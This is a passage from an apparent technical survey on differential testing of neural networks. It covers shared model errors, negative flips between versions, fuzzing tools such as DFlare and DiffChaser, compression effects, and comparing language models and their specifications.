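Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, corrected for a similar effect. They used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered 529 problems about 350 times each. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten and averaged each model's errors on each problem.

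These average errors had a correlation of 0.83 between models. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which raised the correlation. Removing this trend lowered it to between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on how extreme values were handled. This also removed the direct effect of the correct value on both errors, so the remaining correlation shows that the models' estimates went wrong in the same direction on the same problems.

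### Errors in the answer key

If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are scored as making the same error. Suppose a test has the wrong key for 50 questions, and two models answer all 50 correctly. Both models also get 300 other questions wrong, and they give the same wrong answer on a third of them. They then appear to agree on 150 of 350 shared errors, or 43%, when the true rate is 33%.

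Two better models might both be truly wrong on only 60 questions and give the same wrong answer on 20 of them. If the answer key is wrong on another 50 questions that both models answer correctly, they appear to agree on 70 of 110 shared errors, or 64%, although their real agreement is still a third. Wrong keys could therefore account for part of the trend that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

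Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and flagged the answers to 5.5% of the problems as possibly wrong. Removing these problems changed the models' average error per problem by only 5.3%, so wrong answers in the key were not the main cause of the correlation. They say that the models may share errors because they learnt from similar text or because of how people wrote the problems, and that their results do not separate these causes.

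The Colombian test shows why researchers should read the questions that every model fails. Of the five such questions, one depended on a government resolution that the models had not received. Manrique and colleagues describe another as ambiguous and a third as a matter of contested legal doctrine. On the other two, the correct answer was an option such as "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose a more specific one. Only these two look like clear shared mistakes. A sixth question, which one model answered correctly, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

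### Training the models differently

Choosing models that were trained very differently is the most direct way to reduce shared errors. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined a ResNet-50 (76.5% accuracy) with a version of ALIGN (75.5%) by using both models' confidences, and the combination reached 83.4%. They also combined BiT-1k (82.9%) with several models that each scored below 78%, which raised accuracy to up to 86.7%.

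A weaker model can therefore expose errors in a more accurate one if it was trained on different data or in a different way. But the weaker model also makes more errors of its own, so people have to judge more disagreements in which the better model was right. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured the models' combined accuracy on ordinary images and did not search for triggering inputs. A search might find shared weaknesses that ordinary images do not reveal.

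There is less evidence that this works for language models, which learn from overlapping collections of text. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families. Averaging answers from five different models of similar accuracy gave 6.6% less error than averaging repeated answers from each one. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than repeated answers from its best model.

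Letting the models discuss their answers can make the problem worse. Fortuna and Bertalanič had copies of the same model make estimates separately, then see one another's estimates and revise their own in two further rounds. The spread of estimates within a group fell by 93%, but the error common to the whole group hardly changed. A tester who compares the answers after such a discussion will see fewer disagreements, even though the answers are about as wrong as before. Recording each answer before the models exchange information avoids this.

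### Labelling inputs on which the models agree

Labelling a random sample of the inputs on which models agree gives an estimate of how many identical errors they make. Suppose two models agree on 9,700 inputs and are both wrong on 100 of them. A random sample of 500 would contain about five errors, which scales up to an estimate of 97 identical errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 225. If a random sample of 300 contains no errors, the error rate on agreed inputs is probably below 1%.

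Testers can estimate how many errors the comparison misses by labelling a sample of the inputs on which the models agree, but this finds only the few errors in the sample. The sample must be random. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, the models usually repeated their shared wrong answers when asked again, so a tester who labelled only the answers that changed would miss most of these shared errors.

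Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, used language models to classify passages by whether and how speakers expressed solidarity with migrants. The models' errors were correlated, which limited the benefit of combining several of them. People also labelled a sample from each decade, and the researchers used these labels to statistically correct the models' estimates for the whole collection.

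Without the correction, the models overstated how often speakers based solidarity on belonging to the same group. The corrected results were closer to the human labels, in which compassion was the most common basis. The correction helped even though the best models classified individual passages about as consistently as people did. The human labels also had limits, since the annotators often disagreed about the finer categories.

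### Checks that need no second model

A tester can also change an input in a way that should not affect the answer and check whether the model's answer stays the same. DLFuzz does this with invisible changes to images. For a multiple-choice question, the tester can rotate the options so that each appears under every letter. A model that always chooses A will give a different answer each time. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 1 in 64 chance of giving the same answer in all four rotations.

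Ali used a stricter version that counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every rotation. This removed the effect of letter preferences on guesses. What remained was barely statistically significant and seemed to come from two pairs of nearly identical models and Llama-3.2-1B. Checking for correct answers requires labels, but a tester without labels can require only that the model give the same answer every time.

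This check can expose cases where two models happen to guess the same answer, but it won't expose a mistake that a model makes consistently. For example, all 15 models failed a question in the Colombian test whose correct answer was "both". If they avoid that option wherever it appears in the list, they will give the same wrong answer in every rotation.

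## How are regressions between versions of a network found?

In software engineering, a regression is a fault that an update introduces into a feature that used to work. Neural networks have them too. Developers retrain a network on more data, change its architecture or compress it to fit on a phone, and the new version makes mistakes that the old one did not. Testers can find some of these mistakes by running both versions on labelled test data. To find others, they search for inputs that the two versions classify differently.

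### Positive and negative flips

A rise in average accuracy can hide many regressions. Suppose an update raises accuracy on 10,000 inputs from 95% to 96%, so the number of errors falls from 500 to 400. The new version may have corrected 250 of the old errors and added 150 of its own:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 250 |

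The 150 inputs that only the old version got right are negative flips, and the 250 that only the new version got right are positive flips. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between these numbers, so the same gain of 100 inputs could also come from 100 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 500 positive and 400 negative.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate (NFR) as the number of negative flips divided by the number of inputs. It is 1.5% in this example. If *e*_new is the new version's error rate and *b* is the share of inputs on which both versions are wrong, then:

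NFR = *e*_new − *b*

The NFR therefore cannot exceed the new version's error rate. To compare updates with different error rates, Yan and colleagues also divide the NFR by the value it would have if the two versions' errors were independent, (1 − *e*_old) · *e*_new. In the example, this value is 0.95 × 0.04 = 3.8%, so the relative NFR is about 39%.

Two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights both had an accuracy of 78.3% on ImageNet photographs, but on 10.4% of the images one copy was right and the other wrong. Since the accuracies are equal, half of these images are negative flips whichever copy counts as the update, so the NFR is 5.2%. Replacing AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network, with ResNet-152 still gave an NFR of 3%.

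Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 lowered the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85%, with an NFR of 4.89%. Positive flips must then have made up 9.28% of the images, so about a third of all flips were negative. Users may notice the new mistakes more than the improvements. Yan and colleagues give the example of a photo manager that mislabels old pictures it used to label correctly. Software that processes the network's answers may also depend on answers that the old version got right.

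Regressions can occur even when both versions start from the same pretrained network. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two networks from the same ImageNet weights to recognise plant and animal species, and the NFR between them was 7.77%.

Updating a network can also make it easier to fool with altered inputs, which a test of accuracy on unaltered inputs does not measure. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls this a regression of robustness and attributes it to "robustness negative flips".

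### Comparing versions instead of independent models

Two versions of a network usually share most of their errors. When Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice, the NFR was 6.44% and the second network's error rate was 30.29%. Both networks were therefore wrong on 23.85% of the images, which is 79% of the second network's errors. Comparing outputs cannot reveal errors where both networks give the same wrong answer, but this matters less when looking for regressions, because an error that both versions make is not a regression.

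Compression changes far fewer of a network's answers than retraining does. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports results for three networks and copies of them that stored weights in 8 bits instead of 32. On 10,000 test images, the copies of two MNIST networks changed the answer for 9 and 5 images, and the copy of a CIFAR-10 network changed it for 62. The CIFAR-10 network and its copy both had an accuracy of 91.20%, so the 62 changes include equal numbers of positive and negative flips, at most 31 of each.

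The decision boundaries of such similar versions lie close together, so disagreements are hard to find, as in DeepXplore's trials with similar networks.

At the other extreme, the new version may be unrelated to the old one. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures negative flips after replacing a search system's retriever, the component that finds relevant documents, with an independently trained one.

Some differences between versions are intended. If annotators once labeled coots as ducks and later corrected the labels, the new version should give different answers for coots. A tester needs to know what the update was for to tell such changes from regressions.

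The tester can often tell which version is wrong from the seed's label. If both versions classify the seed correctly and the search makes changes too small to alter what the seed shows, the version whose answer changes is wrong. If that is the old version, the input is a positive flip, not a regression. TensorFuzz, DiffChaser and DFlare, three tools that search for disagreements between versions, accept a disagreement in either direction, so their success rates can include positive flips as well as regressions.

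### TensorFuzz: reduced numerical precision

Quantisation stores a network's weights with fewer bits per number, which saves memory and time but rounds the weights. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) trained an MNIST classifier with 32-bit numbers, then cut its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions gave the same answers on all 10,000 test images.

TensorFuzz keeps a collection of images, starting with a seed. It repeatedly picks an image, favouring recent additions, and adds random noise to it. If the two versions of the network disagree on the noisy image, TensorFuzz saves it as a test. It adds the noisy image to the collection if the network's internal values are far enough from any it has recorded before. These values can be the activations of one layer or the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into confidences. Unlike neuron coverage, this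 measure compares whole lists of values, so it is hard to reach full coverage with only a few images.

The noise could change each pixel by at most 0.4 from the seed. TensorFuzz found disagreements for 70% of the seeds, while a random search with the same number of mutations found none. Odena and Goodfellow expected nearly all the altered images to remain unambiguous, but they did not report asking people to check them.

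Rounding to 16 bits can change an answer only when two classes are almost tied, so a disagreement caused by rounding means the search has moved the image very close to the original network's decision boundary. A slightly larger change in the same direction would probably make both versions give the new answer. If the altered image is still a clear digit, the fact that both versions have a boundary so close to it is a more serious fault than the disagreement.

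### DiffChaser: searching near the boundary

*DiffChaser* (2019) relies on the decision boundaries of the two versions being close together. Any input between them must then be close to both, so the search looks for images on which a network gives its top classes nearly equal scores. The search needs the logits but no gradients.

The tool makes 1,000 noisy copies of a seed and improves them with a genetic algorithm. For each image, it sorts the logits from highest to lowest and calculates the fitness:

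|highest logit − logit *k* places below it|

The search looks for images with low fitness, which for *k* = 1 is the gap between the two highest logits. If the three highest logits are 8.0, 7.9 and 2.0, the fitness is 0.1 for *k* = 1 and 6.0 for *k* = 2, so a larger *k* favours images on which more classes have logits close to the highest. The tester can also choose a wrong class and have the search close the gap to it. This targeted search succeeded in 85.56% of attempts on LeNet-5 and in all attempts on ResNet-20.

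If the logits of both networks are available, the search moves half the images toward one network's decision boundary and half toward the other's. If only the original network's logits are available, as when the compressed version runs on a locked phone, the search uses only the original.

The fitness does not measure the difference between the two versions, so an image can lie exactly on one network's boundary even though both versions agree on it. The search also neglects regressions far from the boundary, and *ELODI* (2022) notes that negative flips typically include high-confidence mistakes. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tended to be uncertain inputs, but uncertainty did not clearly separate them from the rest.

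### DFlare: rewarding differences and novelty

Tian and colleagues designed DFlare to need far fewer runs of the models than DiffChaser. It changes one image at a time and works as follows:

1. Start with the seed as the best image so far, and pick a mutation at random. The six available mutations blur the image, add noise or replace random pixels.
2. Apply the mutation to the best image so far.
3. Run both versions on the result, and stop if their answers differ.
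4. If the new image's fitness is at least as high as that of the best image, keep the new one instead.
5. Choose the next mutation and return to step 2.

The fitness of an image on which the versions agree is:

|*p*_old − *p*_new| / 0.001 + *O*

Here *p*_old and *p*_new are the two versions' confidences in their shared answer. *O* is 1 if the pair of complete confidence lists from the two versions differs enough from every earlier pair in the search, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one image has a confidence difference of 0.0504 and *O* = 0, while another has a difference of 0.0500 and *O* = 1. Their scores are 50.4 and 51, so the search ranks the second image higher. *O* can change the ranking only when the two confidence differences are within 0.001 of each other.

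DFlare ranks each mutation by the share of its uses that raised the fitness. It then proposes the next mutation at random and accepts it with probability (1 − *p*)^(*j* − *i*), where *i* is the last mutation's place in the ranking, *j* is the proposed mutation's place, and *p* is one divided by the number of mutations. DFlare always accepts a better-ranked mutation, because the formula then gives more than 1. With six mutations, it accepts a move from first place to third with probability (5/6)², or about 69%, and a move from first to last with probability of about 40%. This is a version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which favours good options without excluding the others.

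Tian and colleagues compared the two tools on 21 pairs of original and compressed networks, with 500 seeds per pair and a limit of 180 seconds per seed. Each query runs both versions on one image. The table gives the range of averages across the pairs.

| Dataset | Pairs | Success rate, DiffChaser | Success rate, DFlare | Queries, DiffChaser | Queries, DFlare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 98% to 99.7% | 100% | 5,812 to 6,663 | 18 to 117 |
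| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 74% to 99.9% | 100% | 1,511 to 2,761 | 4 to 30 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 12% to 21% | 100% | 1,702 to 2,030 | 19 to 34 |

DiffChaser took 158 to 164 seconds on average on the ImageNet pairs, close to the time limit, so it would probably have succeeded more often with more time. The difference in the number of queries does not depend on the limit in the same way.

Most of DFlare's advantage comes from the novelty term. Without it, the average success rate fell to 83%, and the search took about 50 times as long. A compressed network's confidences may be almost identical to the original's, which gives the search no difference to increase. The novelty term lets the search continue in such cases. The choice of mutations mattered much less. Choosing them at random increased the average time by only 9% and did not lower the success rate.

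Ordinary adversarial examples are a poor substitute for such a search. Tian and colleagues generated them for three MNIST networks with two standard attacks, and on average only 18.6 out of 10,000 made the original and compressed versions disagree. If the two versions' decision boundaries are close together, an attack that moves an image across one will usually move it across the other.

### Choosing between compressed versions

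The effort needed to find a disagreement can help developers choose between versions with nearly equal accuracy. Tian and colleagues made 13 compressed versions of the network VGG-16 by pruning (setting some weights to zero) a different layer each time. The versions' accuracies ranged from 86.24% to 86.37%, against 86.34% for the original. DFlare needed far more time and queries to find disagreements when the last layer was pruned than when the first was. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend pruning one of the last two layers.

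DFlare was tested on three networks with between 10% and 50% of their weights altered, to check that the number of queries it needs reflects how much a network has changed. It needed fewer queries when more weights were altered, with correlations between −0.967 and −0.977, though each correlation covers only five levels of alteration. Developers still have to count flips on ordinary inputs to learn how often users will meet a disagreement.

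### DRfuzz: four kinds of update

Developers also release new versions for reasons other than compression. DRfuzz, presented in 2023 and later used for comparison with DiffGAN, finds regressions after four kinds of update: supplementary training on more data, adversarial training, repair of known errors, and pruning. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist adversarial examples, and repair are both meant to change some of the network's answers, so a search that counted every difference as a fault would also count the improvements.

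Like DFlare, DRfuzz chooses mutations using a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for each choice depend only on the previous choice. It favours mutations that are likely to expose a regression. DRfuzz also has a diversity criterion that directs the search towards faulty behaviour it has not yet found.

Repeated mutations can ruin an image, so DRfuzz uses a generative adversarial network to filter out results that no longer look realistic. In its developers' tests, DRfuzz found more regressions than DiffChaser or DeepHunter. Human ratings in the DiffGAN experiments showed that the filter misses some invalid inputs.

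### Inputs that compression harms most

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied which ordinary images are most sensitive to compression. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to distinguish the effect of pruning from chance differences between training runs. They called an image a pruning identified exemplar if the most common answer of the pruned networks differed from that of the unpruned ones. This is differential testing between groups of networks, and it needs no labels.

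They also tested whether accuracy on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes changed by a different amount than overall accuracy did. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on the 50,000 test images.

| Compression | Accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Images whose most common answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | | |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
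| 70% of weights pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit numbers, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Pruning half the weights reduced overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the loss was concentrated in a few classes. Among the classes with a significant change, the average loss was far larger than the average gain. Quantisation did less damage than heavy pruning.

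The lowest counts in the table, 58 and 68, are weak evidence of harm. Hooker and colleagues treated a change as significant if its *p*-value was at most 0.05, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass by chance even if compression had no effect. The count of 2,019 images for 16-bit numbers is surprising, because accuracy hardly changed. The 30 networks may have been almost evenly split on some of these images, so that a few different answers were enough to change the most common one.

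Many of the affected images are hard for people too. Unpruned networks classified only 39.81% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 76.75% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were exemplars:

| Property | Share of exemplars | Share of other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects | 59.15% | 39.53% |
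| Requires a fine distinction between classes | 43.55% | 8.90% |
| Blurred, overlaid with text or otherwise corrupted | 13.72% | 14.37% |
| Drawing, painting or sculpture | 5.76% | 3.43% |

If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a compressed network may answer "paddle" where the original answered "canoe". If the label is "canoe", this counts as a negative flip, even though both answers are reasonable. People therefore need to look at a sample of the flips before treating the negative flip rate (NFR) as a measure of damage.

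Pruning also made networks more sensitive to noise, blur and other corruptions, and the effect grew with the amount of pruning. Comparing versions only on clean test images would underestimate the harm to a network that has to work with poor-quality photographs.

### Successive versions of a driving system

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adds metamorphic testing to the comparison, because two versions of a driving system can behave differently and both be safe. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a system's output should respond to a particular change in its input. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same result for *x* and *x* + 2π, and a tester can check this without knowing the sine of *x*.

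CoCoMagic searches for a driving scenario and a change to it, such as an added pedestrian or different weather, that together make one version break a relation much more severely than the other. Suppose the relation is that heavier rain should not make the car drive faster. If rain makes the old version 1 km/h faster and the new version 9 km/h faster, the difference is 8 km/h. If rain makes both versions 12 km/h faster, the fault is worse, but the difference is zero because the update did not cause the fault.

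CoCoMagic evolves scenarios and changes as two separate populations, and evaluates each member together with members of the other population. This method, called cooperative co-evolution, splits one very large search into two smaller ones. The first scenarios come from records of real operation, and the fitness function subtracts a penalty for scenarios that stray far from recorded conditions. The tester can set the weight of this penalty. With a high weight, the search finds failures that are more likely to occur in use, but it also moves away from rare situations.

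CoCoMagic then summarises the triggering scenarios with RuleFit, a method that extracts short if-then rules from decision trees and weights them in a linear model. One such rule might be that the two versions differ more when it is raining and a pedestrian is near the car. Developers can investigate that combination instead of reading hundreds of scenarios.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested CoCoMagic on only one driving system, Interfuser, in one simulator, Carla. CoCoMagic found more distinct severe differences than the baseline search methods over a wide range of search budgets, while keeping the scenarios realistic. The results also depend on the chosen relations, because CoCoMagic cannot identify a regression that breaks none of them.

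### Training that penalises negative flips

The simplest way to avoid negative flips is to keep the old version, but that also prevents any improvement. Yan and colleagues looked for training methods that lower the NFR while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. Their main method, focal distillation, trains the new version on the correct labels and also pulls it towards the old version's outputs. For each training image, it adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

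(α + β · *r*) · ½ · (squared distance between the two versions' logits)

Here *r* is 1 if the old version classifies the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty counts six times as much on images the old version gets right.

When Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice, this lowered the NFR from 6.44% to 2.35%. Ordinary distillation (β = 0) lowered it only to 3.90%, because it teaches the new version to copy the old one's mistakes as strongly as its correct answers. Ignoring the images the old version got wrong (α = 0, β = 1) lowered it even less, to 5.25%. They conclude that the new version has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images.

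The cost in accuracy depends on how much better the new version would otherwise have been:

| Update on ImageNet | New version's error rate, ordinary training and focal distillation | NFR, ordinary training and focal distillation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-18 | 30.29%, 30.47% | 6.44%, 2.35% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 25.85%, 26.53% | 4.89%, 2.92% |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 22.86%, 23.83% | 4.03%, 2.56% |
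| ResNet-18 trained on half the data to ResNet-50 trained on all of it | 23.81%, 27.90% | 3.56%, 2.44% |

In the last row, focal distillation prevented negative flips on about 1% of the images but also prevented positive flips on about 5%, because it kept the new version close to a weak old one.

Ensembles reduced negative flips without this loss of accuracy. Yan and colleagues averaged the outputs of 16 ResNet-18 networks for the old version and of 16 others for the new one. The NFR fell to 1.70%, and the error rate was about 4 percentage points lower than for single networks. Averaging cancels much of the random variation between training runs, which causes many of the flips. But an ensemble of 16 needs about 16 times as much computation for every image, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical for large systems. *ELODI* describes how to train a single network to reproduce this benefit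 of an ensemble.

### Updates that add classes

Negative flips are especially common when an update adds classes, because the new classes compete with the old ones. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, try to preserve each old class's margin, the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the highest other logit.

During training, the developers add a fixed number to the logits of all the new classes. Suppose the number is 2 and an image of an old class has a logit of 5 for the correct class and 4 for a new one. Adding 2 raises the new class's logit to 6, so the network has to learn to score the correct class more than 2 above the new one to classify the image correctly. The developers remove the added number after training, which leaves the old class with a larger margin than it would otherwise have.

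This handicap alone would make the network poor at recognising the new classes. Ricci and colleagues therefore also distil from two other networks, the old version and a separately trained network that knows all the classes. They compared the method with earlier ones on ResNet-18. "KL" in the table refers to how a method measures the distance between two networks' outputs.

| Training method, ImageNet | Error rate on old classes | Error rate on all classes | NFR |
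|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.40% | 32.88% | 9.15% |
| Focal distillation (KL) | 27.73% | 32.69% | 8.09% |
| ELODI | 27.28% | 32.13% | 7.61% |
| Margin preserving training (KL) | 24.68% | 32.76% | 6.09% |

The new method lowered the NFR by a third compared with ordinary training and left the overall error rate almost unchanged. But its error rate on the old classes was 3.7 percentage points lower, so it must have made more errors on the new ones, which the overall rate does not show. ELODI had more negative flips than the new method but the lowest overall error rate. Developers who add classes because users need them may prefer ELODI.

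### Using the old version's answers after the update

Developers can also keep the old version running and choose which version's answer to use for each input, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes in its review of earlier methods. Always taking the more confident answer is risky, because one version may be overconfident. Suppose the old version answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.95 and the new one answers "dog" with 0.80. If the old version is right only 70% of the time at that confidence, and the new one is right 80% of the time at its own, "dog" is the better choice.

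Uncertainty alignment makes the two versions' uncertainties comparable to try to reduce negative flips without lowering accuracy. It requires no retraining or data. Its success depends on calibration, which Kirsch and Gal found to be worst on the inputs that cause the most disagreement, where the choice between versions matters.

Running two versions also takes more computation, which defeats the purpose of an update meant to reduce it. For compressed networks, Tian and colleagues instead trained a very small network, DRepair, on inputs that DFlare had found to trigger disagreements. DRepair takes the compressed version's confidences and predicts the answer the original would have given. It corrected up to 48.48% of the disagreements in their tests. Because it is trained to predict the original's answer rather than the correct one, it also restores some of the original's mistakes.

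## How does differential testing work for language models?

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so a program can check whether two classifiers chose the same one. Language models write free text, so two models can give the same answer in different words, such as "The meeting is on Tuesday" and "You're meeting on Tuesday". The tester therefore needs a rule for which differences count as disagreements. The tester also has to allow for random variation, because one model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

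### Rules for comparing text

Any comparison rule can raise a false alarm over two equivalent answers or miss a real disagreement:

| Rule | Example of a false alarm | Example of a missed disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the final answers | "0.5" and "1/2" count as different | Two models reach the same number, one of them by faulty reasoning |
| Run the code the models wrote | Two programs list tied items in a different order | The programs differ only on inputs that nobody tried |
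| Score each response on a rubric | Two acceptable responses get different scores | Two responses get the same score but differ in something the rubric omits |
| Ask another model to judge | The judge treats a difference in tone as a difference in meaning | The judge overlooks a contradiction in a long response |

Word-overlap measures are especially prone to false alarms. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) scored summaries of conversations by how many words they shared with a human-written summary, and counted every fall in the score as a negative flip. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, the average score hardly changed (32.1 and 32.3), but 49% of the summaries counted as negative flips. Random rewording alone would lower about half the scores. Requiring a minimum difference, like the tolerance for steering angles, would remove many of these false alarms.

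When language models write code, a tester can run two programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs, which avoids having to compare differently worded answers. A language model could also write tests to determine which program is right, but those tests may be wrong too. *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) therefore treats each test result as uncertain evidence. Suppose a program and a test each have a 50% chance of being correct. A correct program always passes a correct test, a faulty program passes a correct test 30% of the time, and either program passes a faulty test 20% of the time. Passing then raises the chance that the program is correct from 50% to 71%. Failing lowers it to 35%, whereas it would fall to zero if the test were certainly correct.

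### A model's disagreement with itself

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, but its answers can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order can depend on which other requests the server is processing.

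Suppose a tester asks two versions of a model the same yes-or-no questions. Each version gives a different answer on 6% of prompts when they are repeated, and the two versions' answers differ from each other on 9%. Two identical versions would also differ on 6%, so only the extra 3 percentage points are evidence of a change.

The tester has to measure this baseline for both versions. For a given prompt, let *p* be the chance that the old version answers "yes" and *q* the chance that the new one does. The probabilities of a contradiction are:

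- old version with itself: 2*p*(1 − *p*)
- new version with itself: 2*q*(1 − *q*)
- old version with new version: *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only if both versions are equally likely to answer "yes". If the new version gave conflicting answers on 10% of prompts instead of 6%, the average baseline would be 8% and the excess would be only 1 percentage point.

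An excess of 3 points could mean that 3% of prompts went from always "yes" to always "no", or that the chance of "yes" moved from 20% to 80% on about 8% of them, so the tester can't tell from the excess alone how many answers changed. The estimate is also imprecise. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.3 points if the two rates are treated as independent. As many as two thirds of the disagreements could be due to chance, so the tester has to repeat those prompts several times to find out which answers changed.

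Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured such a baseline for Clef-flash and Clef, two Cloudflare models that choose one option from a list. They counted how many of 2,400 decisions differed when they restarted the server, changed the software that runs the model, or quantized the weights from 16 bits to 8 (Q8_0 or FP8) or 4 (Q4_K_M or NVFP4).

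| Change | Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) | Clef (27 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, 16-bit, llama.cpp software | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, 16-bit, vLLM software | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, 4-bit NVFP4, vLLM | 20 | 22 |
| Different software, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit Q8_0, llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit FP8, vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit Q4_K_M, llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
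| 16-bit to 4-bit NVFP4, vLLM | 139 | 136 |

The NVFP4 version of Clef-flash changed 20 decisions when restarted, while the 16-bit version changed none. Averaging the two gives a baseline of 10, so about 129 of the 139 changes are evidence of an effect of quantization. A baseline measured for one format or server may not apply to another. The Q8_0 version changed only 21 decisions, about as many as restarting the NVFP4 version did, but it ran on llama.cpp, where restarting the 16-bit version changed none.

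### Stress-testing a specification

A disagreement beyond random variation proves an error only if the prompt has a single right answer. When it has several, the fault may lie in the model specification, a document describing how a model should behave, which AI companies train their models to follow. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults by searching for requests on which models disagree. They reasoned that an ambiguous or incomplete specification gives models inconsistent training, so different models resolve the same conflict differently.

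They generated the requests in four steps:

1. Draw 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty".
2. Have a language model write a user request that forces a choice between the two values.
3. Have it write two more versions, in which the user already leans towards one value or the other.
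4. Discard refusals and incomplete results.

This left more than 410,000 requests. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%. Doing exactly what the user asks conflicts with giving good business advice.

Twelve models answered each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each value in a pair, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). An automated process then matched each model's response to a point on the scale. Zhang and colleagues used this method because asking a model directly for a score gave inconsistent results.

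A request's disagreement score is the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value, calculated across the twelve models' scores. A disagreement score of at least 1.5 counts as high. Six models scoring 1 and six scoring 4 would just reach this threshold, but eleven scoring 3 and one scoring 6 would give only 0.83. The measure therefore finds requests that split the models into groups but can miss a single outlier. More than 70,000 requests divided most of the models.

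To relate disagreement to compliance, Zhang and colleagues checked the five OpenAI models' responses against OpenAI's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each response complied, and a response failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives results for 1,000 requests of each kind.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
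|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most relevant, since models from different companies may disagree only because their developers want different behaviour. Zhang and colleagues treat a failure by all five models as a sign of a fault in the specification, because if five varied responses all break the rules, perhaps no response could comply. All five OpenAI models failed on 0.7% of requests that produced low disagreement among them and 9.7% of requests that produced high disagreement.

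These ratios overstate how well disagreement identifies faults in the specification. Among requests that at least one model failed, all five models failed 4.6% of the random ones and 6.2% of those with high disagreement among OpenAI models. Disagreement therefore mainly identifies requests that models fail more often, perhaps because they are harder. At least one model complied on about 95% of the high-disagreement requests. The argument that the specification is at fault depends more on the individual examples.

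### Contradictions, gaps and differing readings

Some requests expose a contradiction between two rules. OpenAI's specification tells models to assume users have good intentions, but it also restricts dangerous information. If the requested information could be used for either legitimate research or harm, answering may break the rule about dangerous information, and refusing may break the rule about good intentions.

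Other disagreements reveal gaps in the specification. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges found all the responses compliant because the specification did not distinguish refusals that offer alternatives from those that do not.

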